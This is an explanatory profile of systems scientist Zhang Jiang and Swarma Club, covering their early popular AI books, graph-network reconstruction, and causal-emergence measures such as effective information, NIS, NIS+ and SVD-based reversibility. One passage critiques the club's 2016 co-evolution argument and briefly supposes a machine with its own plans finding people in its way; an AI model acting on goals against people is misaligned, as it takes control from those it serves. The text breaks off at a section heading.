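# Zhang Jiang of Swarma Club on emergence, large models and AGI risk

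## Zhang Jiang, Swarma Club and the early books on AI, to 2016

Zhang Jiang (张江) is a professor of systems science at Beijing Normal University and the founder of Swarma Club (集智俱乐部), a Chinese community for people who study complex systems and artificial intelligence. A complex system is one in which many parts interact, such as a living cell, an ant colony, a city or a market. Zhang has recently studied how to measure what such systems do as wholes. Since 2015 the club has also published books for general readers, two of them about AI and where it is heading.

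Zhang's views on AI can reach more people than a professor's papers usually do, through the club's online seminars, WeChat channel and encyclopedia. He has also advised large technology firms. In a notice for a seminar on simulated societies, Swarma Club (集智俱乐部, 2025) lists him as a former special adviser to research institutes at Tencent and Huawei.

The same reach makes it easy to credit Zhang with other people's opinions. For instance, when Swarma Club advertised a reading group on causal inference in 2020, it called AI that can reason about cause and effect a key step towards "strong AI" (roughly, machines with general intelligence). Club members Gong Heyang, Gao Yibin and Guo Ruidong had started the group. Zhang did not sign the notice, and it isn't evidence of his own views.

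### A career in systems science

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in 2000 and a doctorate in 2006, both from Beijing Jiaotong University, according to Beijing Normal University's *Resume* page for him. He then did two years of postdoctoral research at the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He joined Beijing Normal University in 2008, became an associate professor in 2012 and has been a full professor since 2017. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists several visits, from 2010 on, to the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research in New Mexico. It includes a graduate course on artificial intelligence he taught as an associate professor.

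His grants from those years have little to do with AI. They funded his work on food webs, then the growth of networks, then what he calls open flow networks. In 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation of China began funding a 610,000-yuan project on "collective attention flows" on the web. The method, as Zhang describes it on the *Publications* page of his website, represents a forum or a trading system as a network of weighted one-way links, and adds a source node where the flow enters and a sink node where it leaves. On a forum the flow is users' attention, which is also the main subject of the club's second book on AI.

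### Ants, colonies and coarse-graining

The idea that connects all this is emergence, in which a whole system has properties or laws that its parts do not have individually. The usual example is an ant colony, which finds food, moves its nest and replaces lost ants even though no ant has a plan for the colony.

Swarma Club's *因果涌现读书会启动* (2021), the announcement of a later reading group that Zhang helped to start, opens with a joke about this. The narrator of a story picks about a dozen ants out of a colony while Aunt Ma (马姨, which sounds almost like the Chinese word for "ant") asks whether the meal has begun. The narrator feels sick, puts the ants back and settles for walnuts, even though a walnut looks more like a brain. The comparison with a brain is serious, because no neuron holds a thought, just as no ant holds the colony's behaviour.

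In its 2021 announcement, the club defines emergence as features or laws of the whole that do not reduce to the microscopic level. It describes the self of a small living creature as a second source of causal power, beside the physics of its molecules. Yuan (袁), Lü (吕) and colleagues are more cautious in a Chinese digest of *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024), a survey Zhang co-wrote; he also checked the digest. They too start from wholes that the properties of single components do not fully explain, but they add that interactions between the components can account for many emergent phenomena. Their examples include typhoons and traffic jams, and a traffic jam needs no new physics. The more cautious definition is enough for everything in the two early books.

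To see emergence, an observer has to stop tracking every part. Coarse-graining makes this possible by merging many detailed states into fewer coarse ones. Suppose a colony has 1,000 ants, each either in the nest or out foraging. A full description gives the whereabouts of every ant, so there are 2^1000 possible descriptions, a number with 302 digits. Counting only the foragers leaves 1,001 possible states, from 0 to 1,000. The rules by which single ants come and go are the micro-dynamics, and the rule by which the count changes from one minute to the next is the macro-dynamics. The macro-dynamics may be quite regular even if each ant wanders more or less at random.

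The choice of mapping matters. Recording only whether the number of foragers is odd or even would shorten the description to two states, but it would probably yield no useful law, because a single ant stepping outside changes the state. The club also warns in its 2021 announcement that a badly designed coarse-graining may not yield the desired properties, and says that finding a good one was for a long time a matter of skill.

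### The club and how its reading groups work

Swarma Club began in 2003, when Zhang was still a doctoral student. It describes itself as China's earliest scientific community for AI and complex systems, and says it wants to be a "research institute without walls". Two related organisations have similar names. Swarma Campus (集智学园), a start-up that came out of the club in 2016, teaches complexity science and AI. Swarma Research (集智科学研究中心), a non-profit research centre licensed by the government of Beijing's Mentougou district, runs the club. Zhang chairs the centre's council.

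The club does most of its work through reading groups, which began in 2008. The club counted more than 40 topics by 2020 and more than 50 by 2025. Each group studies one subject and meets online once a week for a couple of months. Meetings usually last two hours, and members take turns presenting papers.

The unusual part is the money. For the 2020 group on causal inference, Swarma Club charged a deposit of 299 yuan, and gave its reasons openly: to filter out people without a real interest or research experience in the subject, and to keep the rest from dropping out. A member could get all of it back in one of three ways:

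- give a talk of at least half an hour, after a trial run
- write illustrated notes of 3,000 characters or more
- reproduce the results of one of the papers and hand in the code

The club gave an extra reward to anyone who drafted a research paper or a detailed plan for a new product within two months of the end and got it past the club's reviewers. In 2021 it began requiring papers to appear in a recognised journal and acknowledge the club. By 2025 it had moved to a points system, in which correcting subtitles or writing encyclopedia entries also counts towards a refund. Speakers and people who start a group get no other payment. The 2025 rules also ban empty philosophical talk that strays from the topic. Members who persist after a warning have to leave, with a refund for the sessions they miss.

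A reading group is partly a class and partly a way of getting work out of volunteers, and it does seem to produce things. The club traces a weather app, 彩云天气 (Caiyun Weather), to a 2013 group on deep learning. Yuan and colleagues count 13 Swarma Research papers in international journals and say most came out of reading groups. This is the centre's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the papers would have been written anyway. Still, the reading groups help explain how a professor with a small research group can work on such a wide range of subjects.

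### 科学的极致, the first book

The club's first popular book was 科学的极致：漫谈人工智能, roughly "The Summit of Science: Informal Talks on AI". The *Publications* page on Zhang's site dates it to August 2008, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the blurb beside that date mentions the film *Transcendence*, released in 2014. Goodreads gives a date of 1 August 2015 and lists 466 pages, and the club says it has been producing books collectively since 2015.

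Dozens of science enthusiasts from the club took part, covering the history of AI and its uses, algorithms, software and hardware, as well as brain science, computational psychology, human-computer interaction, systems science and social science. The tone is introductory, and the stated aim is to get readers past Hollywood's picture of AI. According to the blurb, most people's idea of AI still comes from *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *WALL-E*.

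The blurb enthusiastically describes building a thinking machine as a long-standing human dream and the "summit" of the title. It also raises the question of whether an ultimate AI able to defeat humans will ever really exist, but gives no answer. Leaving that question open was fairly normal in 2015, though a Go match seven months later made it harder to do so.

### 走近2050 and the case for co-evolution

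走近2050：注意力、互联网与人工智能 ("Approaching 2050: Attention, the Internet and Artificial Intelligence") appeared in June 2016, after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March. The book grew out of a 2015 reading group on collective attention flows, so most of its ideas probably predate the match, but the blurb on the *Publications* page begins with AlphaGo and the fear that machines will conquer people.

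The book's answer is that people will spend more and more of their lives in virtual worlds, where they will go for experiences of every kind. While there, they will gladly give the machines a steady flow of attention, which will drive the machines' evolution. Because both sides benefit, they will develop together in harmony, and neither will have to conquer the other.

The blurb doesn't explain how attention leads to evolution, but the subjects it lists suggest two mechanisms. The first is the attention economy, in which games and websites that hold people's interest earn money and are copied by developers, while the rest die out. This is a kind of natural selection based on competition for human attention. The second is crowdsourcing and "human computation", where people do small pieces of work that computers cannot yet do, such as typing out a distorted word to get into a website. Both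 were happening in 2016, and the second fairly describes how companies gathered much of the labelled data used to train AI systems at the time.

The contributors also coined terms for the world they expected. They wrote about a theory of 占意 (*zhanyi*, something like "the capture of attention"), a currency based on it, a "Game+" era, games that design themselves, automated start-ups and a "wishing tree". They also coined 意本家 by taking the Chinese word for "capitalist" and replacing "capital" with "attention".

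Zhang lists both books on his own site, and the subject of the second is close to his research on attention flows. But the listings credit the club as a whole and don't assign chapters to anyone, so this report attributes the argument to the club rather than to Zhang.

This argument has some force as an answer to the fears that AlphaGo raised. If machines depend on human attention, their relationship with people looks more like farming or trade, and a machine that drove people away would lose the attention it needs. People who generalised from the Go match were imagining humans and machines as opponents in a game that one side had to lose.

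This works only as long as the machines need the supply. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself and beat the version that had beaten Lee. One board game doesn't prove that AI in general can do without people, but it does mean that AI's need for them is specific to a particular technology at a particular time, while the argument depends on that need being permanent.

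Co-evolution also need not be harmonious, since parasites co-evolve with their hosts. A system that evolves to hold attention will get better at it, whether or not that is good for the person looking at the screen. "Gladly" is a weak safeguard if the system has been getting better at making people glad.

The blurb describes people supplying the drive and machines changing in response, which leaves out machines with goals of their own. An argument about attention gives no reason to expect a system to behave well if it made plans and found people in the way of them. The book reassures readers about conquest but doesn't address this form of it, which is what most AI safety researchers have in mind when they talk about losing control.

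Concentrated power is a slightly different case, because the club did have a word for it. If attention makes machines improve, whoever collects the most attention gets the best machines and can use them to collect more. An 意本家 is presumably someone in that position. The term appears in the blurb in a list of exciting new concepts, next to the wishing tree, with no mention of who might keep such people in check.

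## From graph networks to causal emergence, 2017 to 2021

Zhang could get a web forum's network directly from the data, because every click leaves a record. For most complex systems, the data don't include the network. A biologist can measure how active each gene in a cell is, hour after hour, without learning which genes switch which others on and off. By 2018 Zhang's group was training neural networks to infer such connections. He calls the general problem the automated modelling of complex systems. In the research summary on his Beijing Normal University home page, he describes it as building a model, including any unobservable links and states, from a system's observable behaviour over time.

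### The Gumbel Graph Network

Suppose a system has N parts, or nodes, and X(t) lists their states at time t. The next states depend on the present ones and on who influences whom:

X(t+1) = ψ(X(t), A)

Here A is an N × N table with a 1 wherever one node influences another and a 0 everywhere else, and ψ is the rule of change. A modeller sees only X and wants to infer both A and ψ.

*A General Deep Learning Framework for Network Reconstruction and Dynamics Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a system called the Gumbel Graph Network (GGN). The first author is Zhang Zhang, not Zhang Jiang. Zhang Jiang conceived and designed the study, and his co-authors ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

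GGN has two modules. The first, the network generator, holds a probability α for every possible link and draws a candidate network from these probabilities. The difficulty is that a link is either there or not. Gradient training works by computing how the error changes when each parameter moves slightly, and it can't do that through a yes-or-no draw. The generator therefore uses a smooth imitation of the draw, the Gumbel-softmax trick. In a slightly simplified form, the entry for one link is

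A = 1 / (1 + exp(−[log(α / (1 − α)) + ξ − ξ′] / τ))

where ξ and ξ′ are random noise and τ is a "temperature". At a low temperature the result is almost always close to 0 or 1, and it lands near 1 with probability α. But it still varies smoothly with α, so the training signal gets through.

The second module, the dynamics learner, is a graph network, a neural network that computes over nodes and the links between them. For each pair of nodes, it computes a message from their two states and multiplies it by the pair's candidate entry in A, which removes messages between nodes that aren't linked. The module then adds up the messages reaching each node and computes the node's next state from the total.

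Both modules learn from the gap between predicted and actual states. If including a link improves the predictions, its probability goes up. The modules train in turns. On a system of oscillators, for example, the dynamics learner gets 30 rounds of training in each cycle and the generator gets 5. Zhang and colleagues say they use this schedule because networks usually change more slowly than the states of their nodes, while a small change to the links can alter the system's behaviour a lot.

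### How well it worked

The group tested GGN on simulated systems, where the true network is known. In a Boolean network, a common model of gene regulation, each node is on or off according to a rule about its neighbours. The Kuramoto model consists of oscillators that pull one another towards synchrony. In a coupled map lattice, each node's next value combines the output of a simple equation, which can produce chaos, with the values of its neighbours. Some of the results are below. The fourth column is a rough calculation of the score for a blank table with no links.

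| System | Nodes | Entries of A correct | Correct with a blank table | Real links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled map lattice, chaotic | 30 | 99.9% | about 87% | 100% |
| Kuramoto, out of step | 30 | 81.0% | about 50% | 70% |
| Boolean, non-chaotic | 10 | 99.1% | about 80% | 100% |
| Boolean, non-chaotic | 100 | 84.0% | about 98% | 51% |
| Boolean, chaotic | 100 | 95.7% | about 96% | 25% |

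The lattice result is excellent. The figures for the large Boolean networks are less impressive than they look, because these networks have so few links. In the chaotic one, each node takes input from four others, so only about 400 of the 10,000 possible links exist. GGN found about 100 of them and reported roughly 125 links that don't exist. In the non-chaotic one, it found about half of the 200 real links and reported some 1,500 false ones.

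In that last test, GGN still predicted the next state of the nodes with 98.2% accuracy, better than the 93.3% of an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences that uses no graph. The opposite happened with ten nodes, where GGN recovered the network almost perfectly but predicted only 69.4% of states correctly, against the LSTM's 84.1%. This is a problem for a method that learns only from prediction error, because a model can predict a system well and still be badly wrong about what influences what.

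The main competitor, a 2018 method called Neural Relational Inference, got between 41% and 57% of the entries right in the tests it could complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the Kuramoto tests they gave it two kinds of measurement where its inventors had used four, so part of the gap there comes from the set-up. They also report that about one GGN run in five did worse than the rest in the lattice and Kuramoto experiments, and that with too little data the method tended either to work very well or to fail.

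The 2018 version could handle at most 100 nodes and assumed that links never change and that the next state depends only on the present one. Later papers loosened the node limit and widened the task. *Inference for Network Structure and Dynamics from Time Series Data* (2020) applies GGN to two kinds of inference problem, including the familiar case where every node is observable. The generator in *A Universal Framework for Reconstructing Complex Networks and Node Dynamics* (2021) samples each link directly, which is meant to make the method usable on very large networks.

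### Graph networks and reasoning

Graph networks also attracted interest in those years because people hoped they would help neural networks reason. A graph network starts with objects and relations, whereas a standard network starts with a mass of numbers and has to learn that the world contains separate objects. In an MIT talk, *Principles and Applications of Relational Inductive Biases in Deep Learning*, Allen (2019) presented this approach as a way to bring "explicit reasoning about relationships between entities" into deep learning, with physical reasoning as the application.

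Zhang is not on record making the same argument. The abstract in Swarma Club's *Deep Learning on Complex Networks*, a notice for a lecture he gave in Chengdu on Friday 23 November (so presumably in 2018), is about whether the technology behind image and speech recognition could be used to study networks. It lists uses such as classifying nodes and predicting missing links. In the GGN paper, Zhang and colleagues mention physical reasoning only to set their own work apart. They remark that most work in the field had gone into reasoning about physical systems with a known graph, and that few people had tried to recover the graph.

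The explicit graph now looks unnecessary as a route to general reasoning. Large language models reason in text without first being given a table of entities and relations. In *Symbolism and Connectionism*, the philosophers Xu and Zhou compare neural networks with hand-built logical systems and conclude that models such as ChatGPT have overtaken the older approach on commonsense reasoning, though they also discuss combining the two. But in a survey described in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, most respondents from a leading AI association doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. The survey recorded their expectations, and models have become much better at reasoning since.

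Zhang's group was using graphs for a different purpose, and the argument for using them there still holds. A geneticist who wants to know which genes regulate which others needs the network itself, in a form that experiments can test.

### The 2021 reading group

GGN users have to specify what the nodes are. For a cell, they could be molecules, genes or groups of genes, and the method doesn't help users choose. The club's reading groups on automated modelling had reached roughly this point by August 2021, when Zhang and others started the fourth in the series, on causal emergence.

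In its announcement, Swarma Club explained the new subject with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The picture spells "reductionism", "holism" or the character 無, "nothing", depending on how closely a reader looks. In the same way, a modeller can coarse-grain one system at different scales and get entirely different dynamics. Most models use a single scale, and the club argued that they miss emergence because it happens between scales.

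The link to causality came from Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist who had proposed a way to compare scales by the strength of their cause-and-effect relationships. The club describes the idea enthusiastically, saying that some systems can grow "new causal arrows" at the macro level that go beyond the micro-dynamics.

The third subject is self-reference, in which a system's macro-level state also encodes the rules by which the system changes. A genome is a reasonable example. Mutations can alter it, so it is part of the cell's state, and it also helps determine what the cell does next. A traffic jam isn't self-referential, because it forms and dissolves according to how people drive and doesn't store any driving rules.

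This is the best available explanation for why the group treated life and self-awareness as a stronger kind of emergence. According to the abstract for the opening talk he gave on 14 August, Zhang planned to describe them as emergence of a higher order. When the club called a small creature's "self" a second source of causal power, it was describing how the creature looks to an observer, and it had no evidence that any physical law fails. Self-reference can't be the full explanation, because a computer program is stored in memory as data and determines how that memory will change, but few people would call it alive.

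### Consciousness and integrated information theory

The reading list also included integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. He starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much the cause-and-effect structure of the whole exceeds that of its parts taken separately. According to the theory, a system with a higher Φ is more conscious, whatever it is made of. A system that splits into independent halves with nothing lost has a Φ of zero, so the theory counts it as not conscious as a whole.

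Hoel's theory is closely tied to Tononi's, and Hoel published the original version in 2013 with Tononi and Larissa Albantakis. Tononi's theory also includes an "exclusion postulate", by which only the level of a system's organisation with the most integrated information counts as conscious. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) says that similar thinking lay behind his own early work, and calls this postulate perhaps the most controversial in Tononi's theory.

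A high score on Hoel's measure doesn't make something conscious. A light switch that stays wherever someone leaves it gets the highest score possible for a system with two states. The reading group hoped that causal emergence, combined with machine learning, might eventually explain how life and consciousness arise. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, list the potential for consciousness and free will in artificial systems among the questions that a quantitative theory of emergence might help answer, but they don't claim that any machine is conscious.

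### Effective information

Hoel's original theory applies to a system with a finite number of states, N, and a transition probability matrix. Each row of the matrix belongs to one present state and gives the probability of every possible next state. To measure effective information (EI), an experimenter imagines setting the system to each state equally often and finds out how much the next state reveals about which one it was. The formula is

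EI = (1/N) × Σᵢ D(row i ‖ average row)

where D(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / qⱼ) is the divergence, in bits, of one probability distribution from another. If all the rows are the same, then setting the state makes no difference to what follows, and EI is zero. If every state leads to a different next state with certainty, EI reaches its maximum of log₂ N.

Take four states. The first three move at random among themselves, so each has the row (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The fourth stays put, with the row (0, 0, 0, 1). The average row is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of the first three rows diverges from it by log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the fourth by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So

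EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

Merging the first three states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always transitions to itself, so the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each row diverges from the average row (1/2, 1/2) by 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than the EI of the finer description, and Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

Merging states can raise EI even though it discards information. Hoel explains this by writing EI as (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ N. Determinism is how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and degeneracy is how much different states lead to the same next states. In the example, degeneracy is zero at both levels. Merging raises determinism from 0.41 to 1 and cuts log₂ N from 2 to 1, so EI rises overall. Hoel compares merging to error-correcting codes, in which many different signals stand for one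 message so that noise does less harm.

### Two objections

Some critics object that setting every state equally often is a choice, and that this choice produces the emergence. The example supports them. The experimenter sets the fourth state a quarter of the time in the detailed description and half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter also sets it half the time in the detailed description, and each of the other three a sixth of the time, the average row becomes (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2) and every row diverges from it by exactly 1 bit. The detailed description then also scores 1 bit, so the emergence disappears.

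This holds in general because of the data-processing inequality, by which merging states can never increase the information that one moment carries about the next. If the interventions match at both levels, the coarse description can carry as much information as the detailed one, but no more. Any gain in EI must therefore come from intervening differently at the two levels. Hoel himself reports a related failure in a system whose eight states form two equal groups, with random movement inside each. He thinks a measure of emergence should identify this system, but EI shows no gain. Because the groups are the same size, giving every state equal weight also gives each group equal weight.

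Hoel replies that the interventions ought to differ. Otherwise, he points out, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved, and no scientist does that. This is a good defence of equal weighting as a convention. In 2025 he also replaced EI with a version that drops the multiplication by log₂ N, and he says its gains hold under other choices of intervention.

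They do survive in the four-state case. With matched interventions that set the system to the fourth state a quarter of the time, the new score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 when the states merge. But the next state carries 0.81 bits of information about the present one at both levels. The score doubles only because the new measure in effect divides this information by log₂ N, which is 2 before the merger and 1 after. Whether the higher score reflects more causation or just a tidier description is still open to argument.

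The other objection is essentially the same, that a better description need not be a new cause. If the molecules settle what happens next, the macro level seems to have no causal role left. Hoel answers with the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. In principle, the position and speed of every particle in the room would predict the reading. But countless other arrangements would have given the same result, so that exact one wasn't necessary for it, whereas the room's temperature was. In his view, this makes temperature the better answer to what caused the reading, even though it is nothing over and above the particles.

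The thermostat example is persuasive as a point about explanation. It doesn't show that temperature affects the room in any way beyond the combined effect of the particles. Hoel doesn't need it to, because he accepts that the macro level can be fully reducible. He also accepts that causal emergence disappears if each micro-state leads with certainty to a different next state. The club's phrase "new causal arrows" suggests a stronger claim. In the four-state example, the coarse law's simplicity and certainty are new, but the law itself follows entirely from the detailed table.

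A researcher can use EI to choose between descriptions without settling the philosophical questions, but still needs a way to find good ones. The number of possible groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten, and Yuan and colleagues identify the computation this search requires as a weakness of Hoel's approach for large systems. The theory also assumes a known transition matrix, whereas scientists usually have only measurements. Zhang's group had spent three years learning dynamics from measurements, and its next project, the Neural Information Squeezer, was a neural network that learns both the dynamics and the coarse-graining.

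## Measuring emergence and finding it in data, 2022 to 2026

A researcher who has only measurements needs a way to choose a coarse-graining, and picking the one with the highest EI doesn't work. Suppose a modeller summarizes an ant colony with the number 1, whatever the ants are doing. The macro-dynamics are then perfectly regular, because 1 always follows 1. Zhang and Liu (2022) point out in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* that such a rule can have a high EI, even though the summary discards everything about the ants.

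Zhang and his co-author, Kaiwei Liu, therefore look for the highest EI only among summaries that can predict the detailed state at the next moment to within a set tolerance. They shared the coding and the writing. In the preprint, they credit discussions in Swarma Club's reading group on causal emergence and thank Hoel.

### The Neural Information Squeezer

Suppose the data contain p numbers for each moment and the modeller wants a summary with only q. The Neural Information Squeezer (NIS) works like this:

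1. An invertible neural network turns the p numbers into p new ones. Nothing is lost, because the network can also run backwards.
2. NIS keeps the first q numbers as the macro-state and discards the rest.
3. A second, ordinary network learns how the macro-state changes from one moment to the next.
4. To predict the detailed state, NIS fills the p − q empty places with random numbers from a bell curve and runs the first network backwards.

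The invertible network in NIS stacks three blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, rescales and shifts the first half by amounts that depend on the second, then does the same to the second half using the new first half. Undoing these steps in reverse order recovers the input.

Training reduces the gap between the predicted and the real detailed state. Since random numbers replace whatever NIS discards, the predictions can be good only if the discarded part didn't matter much. Training therefore pushes the first network to put what is predictable into the part that NIS keeps. After training NIS for each value of q, the modeller picks the value with the highest EI.

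Zhang and Liu also prove that, once training has succeeded, the data and the invertible network together determine the EI of the macro-dynamics. The second network doesn't appear in the formula because the real transitions and the change of variables already determine how the retained variables move, and the second network has to learn that rule. The hard part of finding emergence is therefore finding the right variables. The theorem doesn't help if q is too small to carry what the next state depends on, because then training can't succeed.

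In one experiment, the hidden system is a weight on a spring, described by its position and velocity. Two sensors each report both numbers, with exactly opposite errors, so NIS receives four numbers. Zhang and Liu trained it on 10,000 batches of 100 random starting points. The emergence score peaked at q = 2, the true number of variables, and the macro-state matched the real position and velocity. An ordinary network with the same data and the same number of parameters failed to recover them. The test is easy because adding the two readings cancels the errors completely, and real instruments rarely have exactly opposite errors.

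NIS also handled a larger version of the four-state example, in which seven states move at random among themselves and an eighth stays put. Without being given the grouping, it merged the seven and kept the eighth separate, as Hoel had done, which raises EI from about 0.55 bits to 1 bit. But these systems are tiny, and Zhang and Liu say that NIS works only on small data sets because invertible networks are hard to train on large ones.

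### A problem with units

Setting every state equally often is straightforward with eight states. A variable that can take any value needs a range first, and Zhang and Liu let each one run from −L to L. With some approximations, the EI per variable is then

EI / n ≈ ln(2L) + D − S − 1.42

where n is the number of variables and S is the average logarithm of the prediction error's standard deviation. D shows how strongly the learned rule stretches or shrinks differences between states. EI grows without limit as L does, so Zhang and Liu subtract the micro-level value from the macro-level one. The ln(2L) terms cancel, and they treat the result as free of L.

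D is an average over the range set by L, so it can change with L unless the rule is linear. The score also depends on the variables' units. If a modeller halves all the macro-variables, their prediction errors also halve, S falls by about 0.69, and the emergence score of a linear system rises by 0.69 even though the system hasn't changed. Halving L at the macro level would correct this, but then the ln(2L) terms would no longer cancel. An invertible network can rescale its output freely, so the size of a score means little unless the variables have a comparable spread.

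### NIS+ and learning backwards

NIS compares EI between values of q but isn't trained to increase it. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that objective in a system called NIS+. Zhang is the last author of the paper, which appeared in *National Science Review*.

EI depends on how well the next state reveals the present one. NIS+ therefore trains a third network, g, to guess the macro-state at time t from the one at t+1. Training minimizes the sum over all samples of

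w × |y(t) − g(y(t+1))| + λ × |predicted x(t+1) − real x(t+1)|

where y is the macro-state, x is the detailed state and λ sets the balance between the two errors. Nobody uses g after training. Its purpose is to steer the invertible network towards variables whose past is easy to recover.

The weight w corrects for real systems visiting some states more often than others. It is the density that a uniform distribution would give a macro-state, divided by the density in the data. If one macro-state is ten times rarer than another, each example of it counts ten times as much.

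Reweighting should help NIS+ on unfamiliar data, because it makes the learned rule depend less on which states were common in training. An ordinary network can do well in training while getting rare states wrong, and its overall error then rises if those states are common in the next data set. Reweighting can't supply examples of states that are missing from the training data, so NIS+ has to extrapolate to them like any other model.

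### Epidemics and flocks

In the first simulated test, the group used NIS+ to predict an epidemic ten steps ahead from two noisy copies of the healthy share of a population and two of the infected share. They compared it with NIS, a feed-forward network and a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a few random variables. The models were similar in size, from about 34,000 parameters for the feed-forward network to 37,000 for NIS+. The group also tried reweighted versions of the feed-forward network and the autoencoder.

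NIS+ and plain NIS both predicted better than the other models, even after those were reweighted, so much of the advantage seems to come from the invertible network rather than from maximizing EI. When the group removed all training examples in which a third or less of the population was still healthy, then tested on the full range, NIS+ did best. It also learned the true rule more accurately than NIS in regions with few examples, where reweighting ought to help.

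The second test used 16 simulated birds in two flocks that turned at different rates. Each bird has a two-dimensional position and velocity, which makes 64 numbers in all. The emergence score was highest with eight macro-variables, and when the group traced these back to the birds, four belonged to each flock. This is sensible because a flock's average position and velocity also take four numbers. When the birds started outside the circle used in training, NIS+ made smaller errors than NIS at every distance tested.

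Random turns by the birds lowered the emergence score, while errors in observing them raised it, up to a point. Yang and colleagues explain that coarse-graining can average out measurement errors but can't remove randomness from the flight itself. They also suggest that a machine that maximizes EI could help settle whether emergence is objective or depends on the observer, because the machine would be an objective observer. The flock results count against this, because less accurate observation can raise the score even when the birds fly the same way.

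People also choose the tolerance. The group accepts a result only if the average prediction error is below 0.3 times the data's standard deviation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in the preprint that they chose 0.3 because the relation between error and noise changed markedly above that value. In the epidemic test, errors passed this limit once the noise exceeded 0.01, so NIS+'s finding of no emergence at noise levels above 10 isn't reliable.

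A fixed tolerance would also exclude some textbook cases. Suppose about half of a colony's ants are out foraging at any time, and each comes and goes at random. The number of foragers may follow a steady law, but you can't tell from it which ants are out. The error for individual ants would be far above the tolerance, so NIS+ would have to reject the count as a macro-state.

### Brains watching a film

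The group also used brain scans from 830 people who watched the same film clip. They reduced roughly 140,000 measurements per moment to 100 brain regions, trained on 800 people and tested on the other 30. The emergence score was highest with a single macro-variable, which drew most heavily on visual areas. In scans of 50 people at rest, the score peaked at seven macro-variables, the same as the number of subsystems in the brain atlas the group used.

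Yang and colleagues conclude that one number per moment can represent brain activity during the film. This is hard to reconcile with their own predictions, which deteriorated more slowly with 27 macro-variables than with one. Because the 27-variable model's emergence score was negative, they suggest that it had overfitted. But the predictions were for people left out of training, and overfitting normally makes such predictions worse.

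The score may favour summaries with fewer variables. It is an average per variable, so adding a weaker variable lowers it even if that variable carries useful information. The comparison was also uneven, because estimating how common each macro-state is gets harder as variables are added. With more than ten, the group first had to compress them by another method. The link to visual areas supports the single variable but doesn't show that one is enough.

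Yang and colleagues say that NIS+ needs a lot of data and can misidentify emergence if it isn't trained enough. It also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one, which is doubtful for a brain with memories.

### Reversibility and singular values

Zhang's other approach calculates emergence directly from the transition matrix, without the neural network or the search for a coarse-graining. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) present it in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. Zhang proposed the main ideas and wrote most of the paper, which *npj Complexity* published in 2025.

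A system is perfectly reversible in their sense if every state leads with certainty to a different next state, so the previous state can always be worked out from the current one. To measure how close a system comes to this, they use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value, σ, for how strongly the matrix acts along it. In the four-state example, the first three states have identical rows, so the probabilities of what comes next are the same in all three. The matrix therefore erases two distinctions, between states 1 and 2 and between states 2 and 3, and its singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

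The measure of reversibility is

Γ = σ₁^α + σ₂^α + … + σ_N^α

where α is a power between 0 and 2. Near 0, Γ approaches the number of non-zero singular values and mainly reflects how distinct the states' futures are. Near 2, it mainly reflects how certain those futures are. The group normally uses 1. Γ can't exceed the number of states, N, and reaches it only if the system is perfectly reversible.

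For the four states, Γ is 2, or 0.5 per state. Keeping only the two non-zero singular values leaves Γ at 2 but spreads it over two dimensions, so the average rises to 1, and emergence is the gain of 0.5. Merging the first three states produces a perfectly reversible two-state system, but the calculation doesn't require knowing that.

Zhang and colleagues call this clear emergence, because some singular values are exactly zero. In practice, singular values are rarely exactly zero. Suppose each of the first three states becomes slightly more likely to remain unchanged, with a probability of 0.34 of doing so and 0.33 of moving to each of the other two. The singular values are now 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and clear emergence drops from 0.5 to zero. The group defines vague emergence for such cases, ignoring singular values at or below a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the score is about 0.5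 again.

The cut-off is easy to choose when the singular values have a visible gap between them. In a Boolean network with 16 states, the group found four non-zero singular values and an emergence of 0.75. They then added noise to the matrix, set the cut-off at 0.2, where the gap was, and got 0.69. Without a gap, the choice is much more open to bias, because raising the cut-off removes the smaller values and can never lower the average of the rest.

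EI and the logarithm of Γ have the same minimum and maximum, and Zhang and colleagues prove that Γ sets upper and lower bounds on EI. The two rose together in their tests on many generated matrices. They conjecture that EI never exceeds log Γ, but haven't proved it.

A standard SVD replaces the search through groupings, which helps for all but the smallest systems. For researchers who also want the macro-states, the group offers a method that clusters states by their strongest singular directions. The theory still requires the matrix, which would have 2^1000 rows for the colony of 1,000 ants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this growth and the difficulty of estimating a matrix from data. NIS and NIS+ scale better because they work with variables and never list all the states.

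Measuring emergence without a coarse-graining can also give a score larger than the gain any valid coarse-graining could achieve, a drawback they don't discuss. In a Boolean network with 64 states, they report an emergence of 2.23, which they interpret as the greatest potential gain in reversibility per state. Their own coarse-graining raises reversibility per state from 0.32 to 1, a gain of 0.68, which is the largest possible because reversibility per state can never exceed 1.

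### Hoel's revision and other measures

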